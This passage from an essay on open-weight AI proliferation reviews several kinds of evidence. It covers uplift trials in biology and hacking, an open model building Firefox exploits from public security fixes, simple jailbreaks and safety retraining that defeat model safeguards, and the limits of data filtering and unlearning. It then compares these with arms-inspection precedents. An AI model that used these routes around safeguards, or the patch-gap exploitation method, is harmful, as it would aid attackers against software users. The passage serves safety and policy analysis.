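The short-task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. It was even cheaper relative to Opus 4.5 in the network attack, but it also got less far, so that comparison overstates its cost advantage.

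These prices are for using someone else's machines, and capabilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year. So a well-funded group might get a capability three months after its first release, and a hobbyist nine months later.

### Whether the gap supports premise 2

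Keeping the best models closed has so far delayed the spread of their capabilities by only months. That delay was useful. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But such a short delay can seem to prove premise 2, that only pervasive surveillance and centralized power can prevent the spread.

The measurements record what happens when companies are free to publish and governments have barely tried to stop them, so they fall short of proof. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that it did not cover open ones. The clearest restraint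 came from the developer Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time before releasing them by mid-September. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that this was, as far as the researcher knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

A ban on open releases in one country would have done little to widen the gap. If the United States alone had banned them before Ergo came out, the gap on December 3 would still have been 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese. If China alone had banned them, the gap would have been at most 177 days because of Ergo. If both had banned them and no other country had replaced their releases, the gap would have grown by a day every day, although the models already published would have stayed in circulation.

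Enforcing a joint ban would not require watching the public. A handful of companies produce the leading open-weight models, among them Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, and a company can hardly publish a model in secret. Governments would learn of a breach immediately, but too late to recall the weights. The ban would therefore have to work by deterring companies with much to lose, and it would not prevent anonymous leaks.

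Falling costs are the better argument for premise 2. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level fell tenfold every year. A $1 billion training run would cost $1 million three years later, and governments would have thousands of organizations to supervise instead of a few companies. Preventing models at that level from spreading might then require very intrusive monitoring. But defenders would have had three years to prepare for them, compared with the three months they get now.

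## Experiments on what freely available models enable and whether they can be made safer

The spread of a capability within months supports premise 1 only if the people who get it can do something terrible with it. To test this, researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, or give a model a harmful task in a sealed environment and see how far it gets alone. Most of these experiments concern biology or hacking, and the results in the two fields are nearly opposite.

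### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off, so the AI group had roughly the help that an equally capable open-weight model would give with its safeguards removed.

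Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The three core tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus (a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes). The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

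Four people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or raising them from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would need roughly 900 people, about six times as many as this one had.

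The trial more or less rules out the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. If AI had raised the completion rate to 30%, about 23 people in the AI group would have finished, rather than the four who did.

The partial results mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The team also pooled all the tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance, and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

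A gain that small could still compound over a long chain of steps. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain model, a 1.4-fold gain at each of five steps would multiply a novice's overall chance by more than five. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak actors with a 10% chance at each step, expected successes would rise from 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6. But the trial showed no sign of such compounding. Its pooled estimate for the core sequence was 1.3-fold, no higher than for a single task.

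Participants' records suggest that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, so the AI group ordered materials sooner but did not order the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

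On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which expert scores existed. The models often did better still when working alone. A person who can't recognize a bad answer, or doesn't know what to ask next, gets less out of a model than its benchmark score suggests, and laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text.

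Today's uplift is probably larger than the trial measured, because its models are now more than a year old and people have had another year to practise using them. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, the materials and ready-made DNA fragments, and they never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that, so the trial may also overestimate how far a novice could get.

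### What open-weight models can break into

Hacking is easier to test, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself and the only laboratory it needs is a computer.

Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox in its source code before it ships them to users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap, and during it attackers can use a published fix to find a flaw that users' browsers still have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, try to exploit this gap. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information public at the time. Just opening a web page would have exposed the files on a victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

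The $1,000 covers one more attack by someone who already has a working system. The team spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, some of it on building a realistic offline copy of the target that a criminal might not need. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on an additional, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. About $100,000 of computing aimed at Google's Chrome achieved nothing, though the team doesn't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or prompts.

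Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Even if every fix went out in the next update, about 70% of fixes that appeared at random moments would leave attackers more than 48 hours, the most GLM-5.3 had for any attempt. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

In July, a joint British and American evaluation had found weaker capabilities in an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) tested the model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome, and on AISI's simulated corporate network. The American score in the table's first row and GLM-5.2's result in the second come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

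| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building browser exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. With so few tries, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who could try 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though in a real company each failure might set off an alarm. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it a way in.

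GLM-5.3 followed within weeks and more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on the same browser test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had rewarded the model in training for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company intended. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous capability without aiming for it. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for any openly available model.

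Some of this has already happened outside the laboratory. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at Dream, a cybersecurity company, had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The same article reports the best evidence for the other side, Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

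### Refusals do not last

The safeguards on these models did very little. Kimi K3's stopped none of the hacking the two institutes attempted, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Ament and colleagues' requests after they described their work as a security exercise. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, but the non-profit SaferAI found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

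CAISI points out that people who run the weights themselves can get around refusals, so better refusals would help mainly on Z.ai's own service. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies that run those models can fix such weaknesses afterwards.

### Removing dangerous material from training

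A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Developers use software to screen the training text and discard documents on hazardous topics.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

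O'Brien's team then tested an attack by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The attack takes little computing power. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, it needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or roughly nine hours on one modern AI chip. Collecting that much relevant text and judging whether the result is any good are greater obstacles, which would stop many amateurs but probably not a state laboratory.

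The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge, but they could still reason with it when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find, and does little about a recipe that is already online.

It is also unclear whether filtering works on large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few documents that the filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that the effects of filtering last when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data, but not when they remove a narrow topic or try to teach a habit such as refusing.

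Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
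| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the safer version is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. This may be partly because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already learned whatever was in its own training data. These scores are also for the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker could retrain it on the missing material.

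Filtering may work poorly for hacking, because a model that can write complex software and find faults in it already has most of what it needs to exploit them. Removing all of those skills would also remove the coding ability that users want and that defenders need. Dangerous virology is easier to separate from what most users want.

The Decoder suggests that closed developers' safeguards may have accidentally limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. That model refuses advanced hacking questions, so its answers would have contained little about hacking to learn from. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. Whatever the cause, the effect was brief, because K3.1 Pro came out three months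 later.

### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished model hard to retrain, without changing its training data. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights until the retraining has little effect. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. But Qi and colleagues re-examined this and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the attack often defeated them.

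"Unlearning", or training a model to lose knowledge it already has, has held up less well than filtering the training data. Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of retraining, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000. The steps in the two experiments were not identical, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. It seems much harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to restore knowledge that someone has tried to suppress.

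Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering difficult. That is still worth doing, because people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away, which suggests that removing safeguards currently takes almost no effort.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can retrain its own model as an attacker would, to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained private copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk threshold. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

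This is a better test than checking whether the public version refuses, but its result can go out of date. Someone may later find a better way to retrain the model or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it, and the developer can't then withdraw the weights. The July evaluation of Kimi K3 was less demanding, since the institutes reported no attempt to make the model more dangerous by retraining it. They did usefully publish their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

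Comparing a new model with those already available has its own weakness, because small increases can add up. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and its cuts brought K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's score to below it. The limit stays where it is if every developer follows that rule strictly, but rises if each exceeds it slightly. Even if no single release looked reckless, increases of 5% each time would double the limit in about 14 releases.

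### How far this is from catastrophe

In hacking, experimenters have measured large uplift at low prices, but the harm they have demonstrated is far from civilization-scale. Robbing all of Firefox's users, who number about 200 million, would be a historic crime wave but far less harmful than the death of 15% of humanity. Bostrom's economic threshold, half of world GDP, is now around $60 trillion a year. The NotPetya attack of 2017, among the costliest on record, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, so it would take about 6,000 such attacks a year to reach the threshold if their costs added up. The combined damage might exceed that sum if the attacks brought down power grids or payment systems for months, but none of these experiments tested that.

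In biology, by contrast, the measured uplift is small and may be zero, but a single success with a sufficiently contagious pathogen could be enough to cause a pandemic. The steps that Hong and colleagues left out, from getting the materials to finding out whether an organism spreads, are among those that currently keep novices from causing one.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not settle premise 1 for biology, because uplift multiplies a baseline risk that nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of an engineered catastrophe were 0.1% a year without AI. A 1.4-fold increase would raise the risk over a century from about 9.5% to 13%. If the chance were one in a million a year, the same increase would add only 0.004 percentage points over the century. So people who agree on the trial's results can still disagree about whether to release a model.

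Fortunately, filtering works best in biology, where one failure could be irreversible, and worst in hacking, where victims can usually repair the damage. A developer could remove dangerous virology from an open-weight model and still give defenders a good tool for finding software flaws. But rival developers would have to do the same, because one unfiltered model of similar ability would give attackers what the others left out.

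## What nuclear, chemical and biological arms inspections achieved

If filtering works only when every developer does it, each developer has a reason to check on the others. Governments have had the same problem with weapons for eighty years. Arms inspectors have tried to stop the spread of weapons mostly by visiting factories, although according to premise 2, stopping proliferation requires pervasive surveillance.

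### The plan for international ownership

The first serious plan for controlling nuclear weapons, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, rejected inspection before anyone had really tried it. Advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a US government committee chaired by Dean Acheson. They concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security while countries ran their own reactors, because the plutonium from a power station could also go into a bomb. A ban on military use would tempt rival countries to cheat.

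The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international agency should own the world's uranium ore and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would not have to work out what a mine was for, because it would be illegal for anyone else to open one, and doing so would itself be a "red light" warning. The agency would also do its own research, since a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize new dangers and would struggle to hire good scientists.

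Acheson's committee liked the plan's narrow scope. In its letter introducing the plan, officially titled the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee noted that the agency would take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research as free as possible. The plan would have given a central agency a great deal of power, but only over one industry.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. In late December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland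 abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. The Americans would have had to share knowledge, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that this would probably speed up the end of their monopoly. The Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous summer and might have turned down any version of the plan.

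### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The system that emerged relies on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's group had thought unworkable. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA calls these checks "safeguards", but these are unrelated to model safeguards in AI.

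Nuclear inspectors work much like auditors. They weigh and sample material to check that a plant's opening stock of uranium or plutonium, plus deliveries, minus shipments, equals its closing stock. Their unit, the "significant quantity", is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aimed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

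At a big plant, even small measurement errors can hide a large amount of nuclear material. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without the records showing it. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit.

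Nuclear material accounting does not detect what a country leaves out of its records. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found everything in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings in the same complex. In June 1991, after Iraq's defeat, inspectors photographed lorries taking the enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

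The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also report on sites such as uranium mines and factories that make parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). To decide where to send inspectors, the agency works out how long each state would need to get material for a bomb. It gives the most attention to routes that would take two years or less, especially those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites. According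 to the EU, the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that it has found no sign of hidden material there. The agency was still evaluating another 63.

### Chemical inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to all 193 members, including the great powers. The world's declared stockpile came to 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and by July 2023 the states that held it had destroyed all of it under inspection. The inspections didn't require surveillance of the public.

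Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also visit chemical industry sites. In 2025 they carried out 200 of these inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were at facilities that handle the most dangerous listed chemicals, which have few uses except as weapons, and 59 were at plants dealing with two less restricted categories. The other 130 were at ordinary factories whose equipment could be used to make weapons. Such factories must file declarations if they produce more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

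All this is cheap. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The whole budget is about one cent for each person on Earth, compared with the $140 a head that Bostrom assumed for the High-tech Panopticon. Members still pay late, and in October 2025 the organization used up its cash reserve, which covers about five weeks' work at best.

An OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that country. The accused member can't refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, though three quarters of the OPCW's governing council can block an abusive request. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* lists challenge inspections among the missions the organization trains staff for. No member is known to have asked for one in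 nearly thirty years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser.

Governments accepted such a sweeping right partly because of "managed access", a set of rules that lets the host protect its secrets. Staff may put away papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. They may insist that instruments show only whether a banned chemical is present. Inspectors may agree to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it is hiding is unrelated to weapons. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the strict secrecy policy that covers what inspectors learn. The Additional Protocol has its own version of managed access for nuclear sites.

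### What inspectors found and what they missed

Inspection was most thorough in Iraq after 1991, where a defeated government had little choice but to accept it. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and over the next seven years inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they made more than 700 visits in under four months and found no stockpiles. The US government didn't believe them and invaded anyway, but its own investigators later concluded that there had been none. American spies had also used the inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, which gave other countries good reason to be wary of letting inspectors in.

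In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating but couldn't stop it. In 1992 the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated more, and in 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. It froze its reactor under a deal with the United States in 1994, expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

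The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded the inspection system by trading in equipment and designs. He had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, exposed the network, and in October 2003 the authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Investigators also found digital bomb designs on network members' computers, and nobody could be certain who else had copies. Libya had bought designs and parts but still could not produce the enriched uranium for a bomb when it gave up its programme that December.

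Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and destroyed the weapons it had declared, but inspectors said from early on that its declaration was incomplete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, documents and interviews confirmed that it had deliberately misled the inspectors, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 questions about the declaration, and more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Officials told them the cylinders were gone and, the next day, that they had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard.

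Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's uranium before they lost track of it. When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, that stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors knew much less about the rest of the programme. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the agency had been unable to visit its centrifuge workshops since then. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities.

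The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the monitoring. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. That autumn Iran let them back into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025), but on November 20 Iran cancelled the agreement that had allowed this. Since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on November 19 that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Satellite pictures from earlier in the year had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored much of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

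Iran says monitoring can't proceed while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This position suits Iran, but a country that expects an attack does have a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the programme until one of its directors defected in 1989. This is a problem for Montague's proposal to rely on such agencies.

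Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors also can't learn much by measuring stocks of bacteria, because someone can take a few from a laboratory without leaving a noticeable gap and grow as many more as they like.

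Almost all of this concerns governments, but premise 2 also has to cover individuals and small groups. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released homemade sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground and killed at least 13 people. The chemical convention was not yet in force, but inspections that start with factories making 30 tonnes a year would probably have missed the cult anyway. No small group has ever built a nuclear weapon, mainly because small groups can't make the material. Chemical weapons, however, may be getting easier to make. The OPCW's director-general warned the organisation's conference that the growing ease of making fentanyl and similar drugs, which can incapacitate or kill when sprayed, threatens the verification system.

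### Export controls on encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to contain strong encryption software by classing it as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and the web browser versions they could freely sell abroad used keys of only 40 bits, which allowed about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one by trial and error in eight days, mostly on about 120 ordinary workstations.

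Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a version back into a computer. The US government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000.

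In Commey's terms, the export controls delayed defenders more than adversaries. A criminal or a spy could get PGP, while ordinary users abroad, who used the browser they had, got weak protection for years. The controls also weakened security long afterwards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak keys that programmers had added to satisfy the export rules.

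In one respect, AI models are easier to contain than encryption. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so the government had no single source to guard, whereas nobody can produce the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. But once a company publishes the parameters, they spread as easily as PGP did. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a cheap hard drive.

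### Whether AI meets the same conditions

People tolerate arms inspections because most of them never notice them. Inspectors visit reactors and chemical plants to measure materials, and they don't enter homes or read letters. Governments have agreed to let them in, usually in return for something. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites because every nuclear bomb needs a material that is very hard to make. The table applies these conditions to three things people do with large AI models.

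| | Can inspectors watch a few sites instead of the public? | Could they get consent? | Is there something scarce to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, for now | Only if rivals agree together | Yes, chips |
| Running | Mostly, for closed models | From companies, perhaps; from every user, no | Chips, but less so every year |
| Copying | Only before the weights get out | Not from thieves or anonymous users | No |

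AI training is the closest match to the nuclear case. The largest training runs take place in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and a few companies make nearly all the chips inside. But counting chips has the same weakness as weighing plutonium. If a country had 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 might be enough to train a powerful model.

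The amount of hardware that AI inspectors would have to look for also keeps shrinking. Physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used the same 25 kg threshold for decades. AI has no such minimum, and as training needs fewer chips, inspectors who would look for clusters of 10,000 chips today might one day have to find clusters of 100.

Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a chip has been doing. Spent nuclear fuel carries a physical record of how its reactor ran, but an ordinary chip keeps no comparable record of its calculations. Engineers are working on chips that would. In the meantime, Lilienthal's "red light" might help. If owners had to register every large cluster, an unregistered one would be suspicious whatever it was computing. International ownership would be a much bigger step than it would have been in 1946, when atomic energy was hardly an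 industry. Data centres now serve banks, hospitals and shops, often on the same sites as AI, so an agency that owned them would control a large part of the economy.

Running a model is harder to inspect because the danger lies in what people ask it to do. Two people can use the same chips for the same number of hours, one to design a vaccine and the other a pathogen. To tell them apart, a person or software must read their requests, so inspecting a facility becomes watching everyone who uses it. Managed access is a partial precedent, since chemical inspectors can use an instrument that shows only whether a banned substance is present. But dangerous requests to an AI model have no exact definition comparable to a molecule's formula.

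Once a model's weights are public, copying them meets none of the conditions. Plutonium accounting works because theft reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could check a company's security before a theft, as inspectors of biological laboratories check locks and freezers. After publication, they would have to search private computers, which is the kind of surveillance that premise 2 predicts. Nuclear-style inspection could therefore stop some dangerous models from being trained or released, at least while training needs many chips, but it could do little about a model already on the internet.

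Even for inspections of AI training, getting countries to consent may be the hardest part. By the 1990s the great powers had little military use for chemical weapons, so giving them up was fairly easy. Countries that thought they needed nuclear weapons mostly stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or, like North Korea, left it. AI is more useful than either kind of weapon, to armies and to everyone else, so an AI treaty would have to offer something as attractive as the civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises. Inspectors would also have only the powers that member countries were willing to accept. The OPCW can't open an investigation on its own initiative, even when it is following reports of chemical attacks, as it has in Sudan's civil war.

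### What inspection left in place

Nuclear inspection hasn't disarmed the countries that already had the bomb. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them American or Russian. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, which promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the IAEA has access to only some of these five countries' nuclear facilities and can vouch only for selected ones. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Countries without the bomb have complained for half a century that the treaty polices them while the powerful keep their arsenals.

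The complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal is fair, but the treaty did achieve something. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its account. Inspection was only one reason the number of nuclear powers stayed small, because alliances, cost and fear of retaliation also held countries back. The biggest cuts in warheads, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986, came mostly from American and Soviet (later Russian) decisions and agreements, some of which had their own inspections.

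A similar bargain over AI would probably leave the strongest models with the United States and China, and everyone else would depend on them for access. It could be worse than the nuclear bargain because a government could use a powerful AI model to find out which of its own citizens are planning a protest, which it can hardly do with a nuclear arsenal. Inspectors whose job was to keep such models out of other people's hands would have no reason to object to this use.

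## What mass surveillance has prevented and what it has cost

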